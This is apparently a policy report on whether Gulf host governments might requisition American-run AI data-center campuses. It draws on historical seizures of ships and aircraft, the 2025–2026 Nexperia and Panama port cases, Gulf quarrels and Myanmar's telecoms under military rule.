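| Norwegian ships | Congress authorizes requisition, June 15, 1917 | August 3, 1917 | 49 |
| Swedish fighters | The president announces export licensing, July 2, 1940 | October 24, 1940 | 114 |
| Idle Danish ships | The Coast Guard takes custody, March 30, 1941 | Act of June 6, 1941 | At least 68 |

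More cautious owners could have counted their warning time from earlier events. Norway's minister in Washington protested against the draft legislation in February 1917, about six months before the order to the shipyards. The Ottomans had 33 days between the assassination in Sarajevo and the seizure of their ships, though few people expected a general war at first.

More warning would not have helped most of these owners much. The Norwegians could not sail half-built ships across the Atlantic, and the Swedes could not export aircraft without a licence. The Ottomans, however, might have saved the *Sultan Osman* by leaving a week or two earlier. The operator of an AI campus would be closer to the Norwegians' position. It could stop sending new chips once the host began drafting requisition powers, but it would struggle to get the installed ones out.

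### Whether a Gulf host would do the same

These governments took ships and aircraft they could not buy in time. The *Reşadiye* took more than two and a half years to build, and a large AI campus takes about as long. A Gulf government would face the same kind of shortage if a war cut its ministries off from data centers abroad. For now the shortage would be milder, at least in the UAE, where government agencies can import American chips without a licence. If Washington withdrew that permission in a quarrel, the government would be much more tempted to seize chips already in the country.

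Britain also took ships that were almost ready to fight, whereas the American government never built the ships in three of the Norwegian claims, including Borthen's, and canceled them in 1919. A Gulf host would likewise gain most by waiting until the operator had installed and tested the machines, because an unfinished campus would need chips from the United States that might never arrive. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE are now approaching that point. Unlike a battleship, which Britain could no longer seize once it had sailed for home, the campus will remain within the host's reach for as long as it operates.

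A campus has military value, but it is harder to measure. Armed forces could use it to analyze surveillance images, plan air defense or search their networks for intruders, and would probably need only a small part of a gigawatt. A Gulf government could demand one building or a tenth of the computing time, while Britain could not requisition part of a battleship. A partial requisition is therefore more likely than a complete one, and would be easier for the operator to accept.

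It is less clear how much an owner's weakness or distance matters. The Ottomans, Norwegians, Swedes and Danes could not retaliate effectively. But in 1917 the United States also took ships that American yards were building for the British company Cunard, although Britain was a powerful ally. An owner's strength may have mattered more for the settlement. In 1919 a Fleet Corporation official reported that some American owners had already got their ships back, and recommended returning others to citizens of Allied or friendly countries. The Norwegians were still waiting for payment in 1922.

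American operators in the Gulf have the backing of the US government, which supplies their host countries with chips and helps to defend them. This is the best reason to doubt that a Gulf ally would requisition a campus against Washington's wishes. That backing would protect operators much less if Washington agreed to the requisition. If the UAE needed more computing for its air defenses against Iran, for example, and American commanders wanted it to have that computing, OpenAI and Oracle would have to resist both governments and would probably settle for compensation.

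### Running a cluster without its operator

A good objection to comparing clusters with requisitioned warships is that a cluster may be useless without its operator, which holds the credentials and the models. In 1914, 1917 and 1940, the requisitioning governments took goods that their own industries were building. Britain could use the Ottoman battleships without Ottoman help because it had their builders, spare parts and trained sailors at home. A Gulf host, however, would be taking machines from the country that designs the chips and writes much of the software.

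The American embargo also blocked Sweden's licence to build Pratt & Whitney's Twin Wasp engine, so Swedish engineers had to take existing engines apart, measure every piece and make their own. They tested a prototype in 1942 and had a finished engine in 1943. A Gulf state could not copy an advanced AI chip this way, since it would also need one of the world's few factories able to make it.

Even a merchant ship can be difficult to handle for people unfamiliar with it. On December 12, 1941, the Coast Guard removed the French crew from the liner *Normandie* in New York, and the United States took the ship under the right of angary. Fire broke out 59 days later while workers were converting it to carry troops. The ship's fire-protection system was out of action, and the firefighters' hoses did not fit its French connections. The *Normandie* capsized and never sailed again.

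However, a government can requisition something and keep the experts working on it. In 1917 the Fleet Corporation left the shipbuilders in place and paid them to finish the work. A Gulf host could similarly order G42 and the operator's local staff to keep the campus running, offer to pay the operator's usual fees, and change whose work gets priority. The operator could still shut the machines down from abroad, but it would be doing so to a government that was under attack and offering to pay.

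## Nexperia, the Panama ports and hosts caught between the United States and China

A host country at peace may still act against a foreign company because of who owns it. Since September 2025, the Netherlands has removed the chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese owner from control, and Panama has expelled a Hong Kong company from two ports at the ends of its canal. American officials had complained about both owners beforehand. The Gulf states have close ties to both the United States and China, so a crisis between the two could force a similar choice on them. However, their largest AI campuses have American operators.

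### The order against Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that carmakers buy in huge numbers. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, and plants in Asia cut them into chips, which they package and test. From 2023 its European managers, supported by the Dutch economics ministry, tried to make the company less dependent on China, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). The chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who was also the controlling shareholder of Nexperia's Chinese parent, Wingtech, rejected their plans.

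In December 2024 the US Commerce Department put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies (Morgan Lewis, 2025). On June 12, 2025, American officials told Dutch officials that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave for Nexperia to avoid the same restrictions. On September 29 the department extended the restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies.

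The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). When the Dutch government made the order public on October 12, it explained that the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm European supply, but that normal production could continue (*Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

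Karremans later objected to reports that the Netherlands had taken control of the company. In his letter to parliament of November 19, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he described the state's role as supervision. That is a fair description of the order, but a court went further. On October 1 several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate the business. The judges suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. Wingtech thus lost control of Nexperia. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, published in February 2026, a Wingtech subsidiary still owns the shares and has lost its voting majority only temporarily.

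The government joined the court case and supported the directors' requests, as Karremans acknowledged in another letter, dated December 3 (also titled *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* in the Tweede Kamer's records), though it insists that the case was separate from the order. He also denied that any foreign country had pressured him, which is hard to reconcile with the minutes of the June meeting. But the Dutch had their own reasons to act. Zhang had ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million worth of wafers from another of his companies when it needed about a third of that, and the judges thought this bordered on recklessness. American pressure probably affected the timing of the Dutch action more than whether they had a case.

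### What the Netherlands gained and paid

On October 4 China began requiring licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. This disrupted supply because about 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan, according to the head of its Chinese arm, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. By October 29 the European carmakers' association was warning that factories might have to stop within days, Transport Topics reported. Some of Nexperia's customers halted production.

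On November 1, the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume the exports. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it, and the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presented this as a response to Chinese goodwill. The company still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between sites. The court's measures stayed in force, so Zhang did not return.

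China's pressure therefore worked on the minister but not on the judges. Courts in the Gulf would give an American operator less protection, because they would be unlikely to stop a ruler who wanted to reverse a decision to satisfy a foreign power.

By then the company had split. The Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to China, and the Chinese side was getting them elsewhere and no longer took instructions from Nijmegen. Wingtech's revenue fell 94 percent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, or about $320 million. Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting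 up a rival supply chain.

On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop interfering and confirmed that the officials it had appointed could look for new investors. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says that fines for disobeying could reach €300 million and that the officials want it to keep only the Chinese companies and a minority of the rest, while the officials deny that they are preparing to divide the business. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no force in China.

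The Netherlands has kept the European factories and their know-how, which Karremans says would otherwise soon have left. The tradeoff was a chip shortage for industry in the Netherlands and neighboring countries, and Nexperia is still split in two 14 months later.

When Nexperia split, each side kept what it could physically reach. In a split at a Gulf campus, the host would keep the machines, while the operator would keep the models and the supply of new chips. Each half of Nexperia could partly replace what the other had supplied, because several companies sell wafers and packaging. A Gulf host could replace the operator's models with an open Chinese one, but it would have nowhere to buy Nvidia parts if the United States cut it off.

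### Panama's two ports

CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, had operated the container terminals at Balboa and Cristóbal since 1997 through its subsidiary Panama Ports Company. In 2021 Panama extended the concession for another 25 years without a tender. In his inaugural address in January 2025, President Trump said that China was operating the canal and that the United States would take it back. Panama's comptroller then criticized the extension in an audit and alleged that the state had lost about $1.3 billion in revenue, according to The Rio Times' *Panama’s Supreme Court Just Upended a Key China-Linked Presence at the Canal*.

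In March 2025, CK Hutchison announced a plan to sell more than 40 ports, including its two in Panama, for about $23 billion to a group that included the American investment firm BlackRock. Beijing objected, and the sale was still pending when Panama's Supreme Court ruled on the concession ten months later. For an American data-center operator, Washington could be the obstacle instead, because the operator might need its permission to sell the machines to an owner whom the host and China would accept.

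The court announced on January 29, 2026, that the laws behind the concession were unconstitutional. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Court Finds CK Hutchison's Port Terminal Concession Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the governments of Hong Kong and China denounced the decision and hinted at political motives. Beijing also promised measures to protect the company. It could hurt Panama because thousands of merchant ships fly the Panamanian flag and many of them call at Chinese ports.

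President José Raúl Mulino said Panama Ports would run the terminals until the proceedings ended, and APM Terminals, part of the Danish shipping group Maersk, would then take over until a new tender, according to the shipping site gCaptain. On February 23 the government ordered the Panama Maritime Authority to occupy both ports for "reasons of urgent social interest". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the decree covered all movable property inside or outside the terminals, including cranes, vehicles, computer systems and software. A Maersk affiliate took over Balboa, and a subsidiary of the shipping line MSC took over Cristóbal.

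The decree should worry anyone who runs a data center because it explicitly covered software and applied beyond the terminals. Moving equipment to a warehouse across town would not have saved it. Panama Ports, a party to the dispute, alleges that the new operator at Balboa has used the company's facilities and information, in a press release quoted in JURIST's *Hong Kong multinational brings arbitration proceedings against Maersk*. It describes the change of operators as a prearranged scheme. Even without a scheme, Panama could expel one operator quickly because another was ready to start.

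Panama gained the terminals and removed one of Washington's complaints, but it may still owe compensation. Panama Ports has claimed $2 billion in arbitration, according to IISD's *Panama Faces USD 2 Billion Claim After Supreme Court Annuls Strategic Port* (2026). Its parent, CK Hutchison, began a second case in August for more than $1.5 billion, according to gCaptain's *CK Hutchison Seeks $1.5 Billion for Loss of Panama Assets* (2026). The two claims may overlap, and tribunals often award much less than claimants ask. The government has agreed to pay $3.8 million for lawyers in the parent's case, according to La Prensa's *MEF pagará $3.8 millones a firma internacional por arbitraje con CK Hutchison* (2026).

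### How early the owners could have known

The table counts the time to the Dutch order of September 30, 2025, and to the Panamanian occupation of February 23, 2026.

| Asset | Warning sign | Time before the host acted |
|---|---|---|
| Nexperia | The United States puts Wingtech on the Entity List, December 2024 | About 10 months |
| Nexperia | American officials tell the Dutch that Zhang must go, June 12, 2025 | 110 days |
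| Nexperia | The United States extends the list to subsidiaries, September 29, 2025 | 1 day |
| Panama ports | Trump says China operates the canal, January 20, 2025 | 13 months |
| Panama ports | Lawyers challenge the concession as unconstitutional, February 2025 | About a year |
| Panama ports | The Supreme Court rules against the concession, January 29, 2026 | 25 days |

The June meeting was confidential, so Wingtech may not have known exactly what the Americans had said, but the Dutch ministry warned Nexperia that month that the new restrictions could do it serious harm. For most of a year, therefore, a foreign power was openly hostile to each owner and the host government had not yet acted. Wingtech had no warning of which law the Dutch would use, because nobody had used the act in 73 years. CK Hutchison could see the legal case against it building. Panama's attorney general called the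 contract unconstitutional in the same month that the lawyers filed their suit, and the comptroller filed his own suits in July 2025. An operator would learn more by watching which governments object to it and who is challenging its contract in court than by listing the host's emergency laws.

### What would have to change for American owners

The Netherlands and Panama each moved against an owner that the United States distrusted, and both could expect US approval. A Gulf government that seized an American company's machines would be acting against its main arms supplier and the source of its chips. Three changes could weaken that deterrent.

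The United States might stop protecting the host, or protect it so badly that the host saw little to lose by seizing a data center. The war with Iran has already moved Gulf opinion somewhat in this direction. China might become able to replace American supply with good enough chips and engineers to run them, which would give the host a replacement operator, as Panama had in Maersk. Or Washington might cut the host off first, for example by withdrawing the export permission it gave the UAE in July 2026. This third change seems the most likely to matter, because the host would then have no new supply left to lose.

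China would also need a way to put pressure on the host. It buys a great deal of Gulf oil, and its companies make most of the world's solar panels and large batteries, which the region's data centers will need. Its licensing rule for Nexperia suggests how such pressure might work, since the resulting shortage of cheap parts led a Dutch minister to change policy within seven weeks. But China was asking the Dutch to reverse a decision they had made, and persuading a Gulf ruler to break with the Americans would be much harder.

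### Gulf ties with both powers

So far the UAE has given way to Washington on specific issues while keeping its wider relationship with Beijing. In 2021 it stopped Chinese construction at Khalifa Port, near Abu Dhabi, after American officials said they suspected a military purpose, but the Chinese shipping company Cosco kept its container terminal there. Emirati phone networks continued to use Huawei equipment, and the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang in 2023 and 2024.

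G42 followed a similar pattern. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides. Besides removing its Huawei equipment, G42 said early in 2024 that it had given up its Chinese investments, including a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company also linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund that held many of these investments.

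This was probably a compromise that American officials understood, though one could see it as a trick. They mainly wanted to keep Chinese equipment and engineers away from American chips, and a passive stake in ByteDance did not threaten that. Still, the same prince has interests on both sides, so in a crisis he could lose something by offending either power.

Saudi Arabia has also avoided choosing between the United States and China. Huawei opened a group of cloud data centers in Riyadh in 2023. Alibaba sells cloud services there too, and has data centers in Dubai, in the UAE. If Gulf governments followed the Dutch or Panamanian example, these Chinese-run sites would be the likely targets.

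### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, a host country could serve both the United States and China from the same data center. American rules made it hard for Chinese companies to import advanced chips, but the companies could rent them in other countries. Malaysia became a popular place to do this, and ByteDance rents a great deal of capacity there.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, makes this much harder. The rule, from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

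Malaysia has more to lose from the rule than the UAE does. Chinese customers are a large part of its market, and if they leave, its data centers will need other tenants for halls already built. Stargate UAE is meant mainly for American companies, so it has fewer Chinese customers to lose. The rule may even reduce the danger of a sudden break, because a host with no Chinese users on its campus will not have to expel any during a crisis.

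But it also removes a reason for China to want the campus left alone. Beijing would be slower to push for closing a site Chinese companies were using.

### A Taiwan crisis

Suppose that in 2028 Chinese ships begin stopping vessels bound for Taiwan, and the United States sends a fleet to escort those vessels. American and Chinese forces exchange fire. Washington asks its partners to cut off Chinese companies' access to advanced computing. Beijing warns that it will treat any country whose data centers support American forces as a participant in the conflict.

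The host could side with Washington. At an American-run campus, it would only have to keep the power on, because the operator would obey US orders and block Chinese accounts remotely. G42 could block them on its own machines, and the government could put Huawei's and Alibaba's local sites under supervision. The UAE's past conduct is evidence for this response. G42 chose American chips when it had to choose, and construction of Stargate UAE continued after Iran had threatened it by name. In this case the host would not seize an American campus, but it might seize a Chinese site.

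A neutral host would restrict both sides. The UAE has some history of neutrality. In February 2022 it abstained on a UN Security Council resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and it did not join the Western sanctions. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war offers an old legal model. It allows a neutral country to leave its telegraph and telephone cables open to both sides, but any restriction must apply to both equally. Nobody has settled whether a data center counts as a cable under this rule.

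A neutral host might forbid military work on the campus, but it would struggle to enforce the ban because it cannot see what encrypted jobs the operator is running. It would have to trust the operator's word, demand access to the machines or limit the campus's electricity. If the operator refused access, the host could end up seizing the campus to enforce its neutrality. Malaysia is more likely than the UAE to try such a ban, since it has no American bases to protect and many Chinese customers to placate.

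The possibility with the least evidence is that the host takes over the data center to keep out both the United States and China. The Dutch order and the Panamanian decree show that governments can find the legal means, but in each case the host pushed out one side, which satisfied the other. Keeping both out would anger both, and the host would also need people to run the machines.

A long war over Taiwan would make this option more attractive, however. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. If a blockade stopped its exports, Washington would have few new chips to offer or withhold as a way of keeping hosts loyal. The chips already installed in Abu Dhabi would be almost irreplaceable, so both the United States and China would want the campus more. The United States might also move ships and air defenses from the Gulf to the Pacific, which would leave it less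 able to hold the campus.

In the first weeks, a Gulf government would most likely call itself neutral in public and let the American operators cut off Chinese users without comment. This would not hurt its relations with Washington, and it would give Beijing a public position to accept. The government could keep this up until China named the campus as a military target or the Americans asked to use it openly for the war. It would then want to know what was running on the machines, and whether the partnership continued could depend on the operator's answer.

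## The Qatar blockade and the Saudi–UAE split

Quarrels among the Gulf monarchies could also affect an AI campus. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar and closed their borders to it for three and a half years. In December 2025 Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had led that blockade, clashed over Yemen. Both quarrels disrupted trade and payments, but no foreign company appears to have lost control of a plant in the Gulf monarchies because of them.

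### A blockade at a day's notice

The three monarchies had long accused Qatar of supporting Islamist groups. Arab News' *The boycott of Qatar* recounts that they withdrew their ambassadors in 2014 and agreed to send them back that November, after Qatar accepted some of their demands. A company in Qatar therefore had about three years of strategic warning that the dispute might resume.

The blockade began over a fabricated news story. In late May 2017 a hacker broke into the state-run Qatar News Agency and planted quotes in which the emir appeared to praise Iran, according to TeachMideast's *One Year of the Qatar Blockade*. Qatar disowned the quotes and accepted the FBI's help in investigating, but its neighbors treated the quotes as real.

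On June 5, less than two weeks after the hack, the three monarchies announced that they would close their airspace and waters to Qatar within 24 hours. Saudi Arabia also closed Qatar's only land border. *Economic diplomatic blockade on Qatar*, an alert to businesses from the consultancy Control Risks, says the three governments gave their own citizens 14 days to leave Qatar. An employer in Doha could therefore lose staff as well as supplies.

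Qatar had been getting about 40 percent of its food from Saudi Arabia, and shoppers emptied supermarket shelves, according to Fanack, a website on the region's history and politics. Much of Qatar's other cargo had come on large ships to Jebel Ali, Dubai's main port, where dockworkers moved it to smaller ones. Shipping lines soon rerouted this cargo through Oman. Banks in the boycotting countries pulled money out of Qatar, and the Qatari government replaced it from its own reserves. Qatar Airways had to fly around its neighbors, often over Iran.

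Qatar adjusted quickly because it was rich and could still export gas by sea. Egypt and the UAE at first barred its gas tankers from refueling in their ports, but by mid-June the UAE had relaxed the ban at Fujairah. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) concluded that the apparent blockade of the gas market was closer to a "sporadic boycott". The neighbors began reopening their borders in January 2021, although Qatar had conceded very little.

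The 2017 blockade would have hurt an AI campus in Qatar most during construction, because the country imported much of its building material from other Gulf states. Chips could still have come on direct flights from Asia. The American air base at Al Udeid did not stop the blockade, so a nearby base doesn't guarantee that an operator's supply routes will stay open.

### The pipeline that both sides spared

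Throughout the blockade, Qatar kept sending gas to the UAE, one of the blockading countries, through the Dolphin pipeline. The pipeline opened in 2007 and runs 364 kilometers under the sea. Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala owned 51 percent of the operating company, and the American company Occidental and the French company Total shared the rest, according to World Oil's *UAE needs Qatari natural gas to keep Dubai's lights on*.

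Estimates of the UAE's dependence on Qatari gas vary because they measure different things. An analyst at S&P Global put the Dolphin pipeline's share at about 20 percent of the country's total gas demand, while MEED's *Qatar will not halt Dolphin pipeline gas supply* puts it at 30 percent of the gas used for power generation. The same article quotes Qatar's foreign minister, who had a reason to make the dependence sound large. He thought Qatari gas produced 30 to 40 percent of Emirati electricity and 80 percent of Dubai's, but admitted he was not sure of the numbers.

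The National's *Gas supplies keep flowing as Qatar diplomatic spat flares* noted at the time that the UAE's order closed its waters to Qatar but did not mention the pipeline beneath them. The UAE could have replaced the few shiploads of liquefied gas it bought from Qatar each month, but the piped flow was too large to replace fully, according to a Reuters report in The Peninsula.

It is harder to explain why Qatar didn't cut off the UAE's gas. The contract had a force majeure clause, which excuses a supplier from delivering in extraordinary circumstances, but the head of Qatar Petroleum said the company would not stop supplies, according to SweetCrudeReports' *Qatar won’t cut gas to UAE* (2017). Qatar supplied 30 percent of the world's liquefied gas and probably did not want its other customers to worry that it might cut them off too. The pipeline also served Oman, whose ports Qatar needed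 during the blockade. When the Dolphin pipeline broke down for several days in April 2019, Qatar sent the UAE extra liquefied gas by ship, according to Reuters' *Qatar ships LNG to UAE after Dolphin pipeline outage* (2019).

About 1.8 billion cubic feet of the pipeline's gas stayed in the UAE each day. At about 0.3 kilowatt-hours of heat per cubic foot, that is roughly 23 gigawatts of heat, or 11 gigawatts of electricity from plants that convert half of it. If they ran on gas alone, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster would need about a tenth of that share, and the full 5-gigawatt campus would need almost half.

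Nuclear reactors have reduced the UAE's dependence on Dolphin gas since 2017. But a sudden loss of that gas in August, when air conditioners are running hardest, would still force the government to decide who goes without power, and a data center is easier to switch off than a city. The operator would lose computing time but keep control of the machines.

War may threaten Qatari gas supplies more than a boycott does. *The United Arab Emirates* (Krasna 2026), a paper for Tel Aviv University's Moshe Dayan Center, reports that the fighting with Iran had largely shut down Qatar's energy industry by June 2026.

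### From Mukalla to the OPEC exit

Saudi Arabia and the UAE intervened together in Yemen in 2015 against the Houthis but later supported different local allies. In December 2025 the Southern Transitional Council, a UAE-backed separatist group, seized much of Hadramout and Mahra provinces and came close to the Saudi border. Saudi Arabia bombed the separatists and a weapons shipment at the port of Mukalla that it linked to the UAE. The UAE then announced that it had withdrawn all its forces from Yemen. Krasna calls the Saudi strikes the first direct military confrontation between the two states. He dates the Mukalla bombing to January, but most accounts put it in late December.

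The quarrel soon spread to oil and money. On April 28, 2026, the UAE announced that it was leaving OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, after 59 years. It gave two days' notice, according to AGSI's *A Saudi-UAE Thaw?*. *Wither the GCC?*, from the Middle East Institute, NUS, in Singapore, explains that OPEC's quota let the UAE pump 3.4 million barrels a day, although it could produce 4.85 million. The UAE had complained about the quota for years, so it had a commercial reason to leave even without the clash in Yemen. Its bad relations with Saudi Arabia probably made it easier to leave so abruptly.

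By early July, Saudi banks had been delaying or canceling transfers to the UAE for more than a month. Some businesses routed payments through third countries, and some people carried large amounts of cash between the two states, according to Semafor's *Saudi UAE tensions hit money flows*. In August, a Reuters report by Azhari (2026), *Exclusive-Saudi Arabia tightens anti-crime oversight on UAE-bound bank transfers*, offered a possible explanation. Saudi Arabia had put payments to the UAE under checks meant for countries with a high risk of money laundering. It did not announce the change, so a company might not have known until a payment failed to arrive.

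The two governments began to reconcile in public on July 21, when a Saudi minister and an Emirati official posted similar messages of friendship at exactly 7 p.m. (Azhari, 2026, *Saudi, UAE ministers use social media to signal unity*). The reconciliation was uneven at first. The UAE joined neither the naval alliance that Saudi Arabia launched that month to protect Red Sea shipping nor the defense agreement that Saudi Arabia signed with Turkey and Pakistan in August.

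Relations improved faster in the autumn, while the Houthis were firing missiles and drones at Saudi Arabia. On September 29 Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the Emirati vice president, met Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman in the kingdom. It was the first visit by a senior Emirati official since the rift, according to The Straits Times' *UAE vice president visits Saudi Arabia in first visit since rift* (2026). The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed meets Saudi Arabia's Minister of Defence in Abu Dhabi* (2026) shows that Prince Khalid bin Salman, the Saudi defense minister, met the Emirati president there on October 18. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, also attended the meeting.

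Prince Khalid announced a defense cooperation agreement with Qatar on December 1, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and Qatar sign defense cooperation agreement* (2026). Borbon and colleagues date the signing to November 30. Qatar had signed a mutual defense agreement with Turkey less than a month earlier, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia, Qatar sign defense cooperation agreement*. The Saudi agreement is more likely a response to the wars with Iran and the Houthis than a move against the UAE.

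The Singapore institute had expected a long "cold peace" unless a major shock pushed the two countries together. The renewed fighting with the Houthis seems to have been such a shock. If so, the reconciliation may not outlast the fighting, because they still compete for the same companies and investors.

### What a campus needs from the neighbors

The table compares the links that mattered in each quarrel.

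| Link | Qatar and its neighbors, 2017–2021 | Saudi Arabia and the UAE, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Piped gas | Kept flowing from Qatar to the UAE | Not at stake, because the UAE's piped imports come from Qatar |
| Shared power grid | No known cutoff | No known cutoff |
| Data cables | No known cutoff | No known cutoff |
| Airspace | The neighbors closed it to Qatar | No known closure |
| Trucked goods | Saudi Arabia closed the border | No known closure |
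| Money | Banks withdrew funds from Qatar | Saudi banks delayed or returned transfers |

The evidence on the grid and the cables is weak, because a short or partial interruption might never have become public. The shared grid runs 1,400 kilometers from Kuwait to Oman, according to Sputnik Arabic's *من الكويت إلى عُمان بطول 1400 كيلومتر* (2026), and is most useful when demand peaks in summer. A campus would rely mainly on power plants in its own country, and losing the shared grid would matter most in an emergency. This could change if the UAE and Saudi Arabia start trading large amounts of electricity. On October 8 they signed a memorandum on connecting their grids, trading power and building a rail link, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia, UAE sign MoU on power grid, rail links* (2026). So far it commits them mostly to studies and general principles.

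Data cables matter more than the other links for controlling the machines, because the operator revokes credentials and deletes model weights over the network. A neighbor that cut the cables could therefore unintentionally help a captor. But it would have to cut nearly all of them, because an order to lock the machines takes very little bandwidth and could go by satellite. The UAE also has a coast outside the Strait of Hormuz, where cables can land without crossing Saudi territory.

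The UAE could not be blockaded as tightly as Qatar was, because it also borders Oman. Krasna notes that any overland route from the UAE, Qatar or Bahrain toward the Mediterranean has to cross Saudi Arabia, but the UAE is considering a faster rail connection to the Omani port of Sohar. A campus in Qatar, where Brookfield plans to invest, would be more exposed. Saudi Arabia has long coasts on two seas and its own gas, so a quarrel would mostly just inconvenience the facility that Amazon is developing with Humain.

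The delayed payments of 2026 are probably the best guide to what an operator should expect from another quarrel. A contractor in Dubai might wait months for money from Riyadh, which would slow work down. Saudi Arabia can also make companies choose between the two countries. Under a program it began in 2021, a foreign company that wants Saudi government contracts must put its regional headquarters in the kingdom. This pressure affects where a company builds its next campus more than who runs the existing one.

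### How a quarrel could lead to a seizure

Closing a border makes a campus more expensive to run but doesn't give anyone else control of it. In Yemen, by contrast, Saudi pressure forced the Emiratis out. Saudi Arabia had aircraft overhead and Yemeni allies on the ground who could move in when Emirati forces left. It has no comparable allies inside the UAE.

Somalia's part in the Saudi–UAE split shows that canceling an agreement achieves little if the government doesn't control the territory. In January 2026, after a Saudi diplomatic push, Somalia canceled all its agreements with the UAE, in part over Emirati deals for the ports of Berbera and Bosaso. But Berbera is in breakaway Somaliland and Bosaso is in self-governing Puntland, so the Somali government had no police or soldiers at either port to enforce its decision. A Gulf government that canceled a data-center operator's lease would have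 police or soldiers at the site to enforce the cancellation.

A neighbor could therefore try to make the host state act for it. In June 2017 the four boycotting states gave Qatar 13 demands, including that it close a Turkish military base. Qatar refused, and Turkey sent more troops. A neighbor might similarly refuse to reopen the border until the host removed an American operator. A host as rich as Qatar could refuse, especially with American support. Bahrain would find it much harder to refuse Saudi Arabia, which sent troops in 2011 to protect Bahrain's ruling family.

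A neighbor could also support a rival claimant to the throne. In August 2017 Saudi Arabia began promoting Sheikh Abdullah bin Ali Al Thani, a little-known relative of Qatar's emir whose branch of the family had lost power in 1972. He won no visible support in Qatar. In January 2018 he appeared in a video saying that the UAE was holding him against his will, which Emirati officials denied. Kuwait's emir, who was mediating, said in September 2017 that military action had been averted, but the four boycotting states said they had never considered any.

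This could threaten a campus only if the claimant had supporters in the host's army or ruling family and the neighbor were willing to recognize him and send money or troops. The danger would be greatest during a disputed succession, when a claimant might already have armed supporters and need only foreign recognition.

An emirate could also break with the UAE and take the data centers on its territory with it. This is very unlikely today, because the other emirates depend on Abu Dhabi's money, and Stargate UAE is in Abu Dhabi itself. It would matter more if the authorities put data centers in the mountains of Ras al-Khaimah and Fujairah, as they are considering. The breakaway ruler would need a foreign protector strong enough to keep Abu Dhabi's forces out, and Saudi Arabia is the only neighbor that could plausibly do this. He would also need Washington's approval to import more chips, since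 the current permission covers approved recipients in the UAE, and his emirate would no longer be part of it.

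## Myanmar, Sudan and Libya: divided control during civil conflict

Civil conflict split control of mobile networks in Sudan and of the oil industry in Libya. Fighters could stop either business within hours but struggled to profit from it, because their enemies held the customers or the legal right to sell. In Myanmar, where a coup set off a civil war, the army was in a stronger position because it also decided who could buy a foreign company's network.

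### Soldiers in Myanmar's data centers

Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021, and sent soldiers into telecom data centers that night to cut the internet. One of the companies was Telenor, a Norwegian operator with 18 million customers in a country of 54 million. According to Telenor (2025), soldiers arrived at about 2 a.m., ransacked its Mandalay site, switched off the equipment improperly and tore out cables, including those of the fire-fighting system. Soldiers elsewhere cut wires without knowing what they were cutting, according to a New York Times report in the Deccan Herald. Providers lost service at different times, which the Internet Society's *National shutdown* interprets as a sign that the army had no central way to shut off the internet.

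Most connections came back within hours. From then on the army mainly gave orders, telling operators to shut down the internet at night, block Facebook and cut off the phone numbers of activists and lawyers. Telenor and Qatar's Ooredoo, the two foreign-owned operators, complied with many of these orders. Their executives protested at first, but the authorities told them to keep quiet or risk losing their licenses, according to *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer News. An industry source told Reuters that if a company refused, soldiers could "just come in with guns and cut the wires".

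The army could cut cables without help, but it needed the operators' engineers to block a single website while keeping the banks online. It therefore had good reason to leave the companies in place and threaten them.

### What Telenor refused and what it handed over

The army also wanted to monitor communications. In late 2019, officials raised the idea of "lawful intercept" equipment, which lets the authorities follow calls, messages and locations directly, and in late 2020 they pressed operators to install it. Telenor warned publicly on December 3, 2020, two months before the coup, that Myanmar's laws did not protect customers well enough for such a system.

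Telenor bought, installed and tested the equipment but never activated it, according to the *Final Statement* (2025) of Norway's National Contact Point, which examines complaints against companies under OECD guidelines. Activating the equipment would have breached European and Norwegian sanctions and Telenor's human rights policy. When Telenor kept refusing after the coup, the regime stopped key foreign staff from leaving the country. The company has since said it would probably have activated the equipment if its employees had been threatened.

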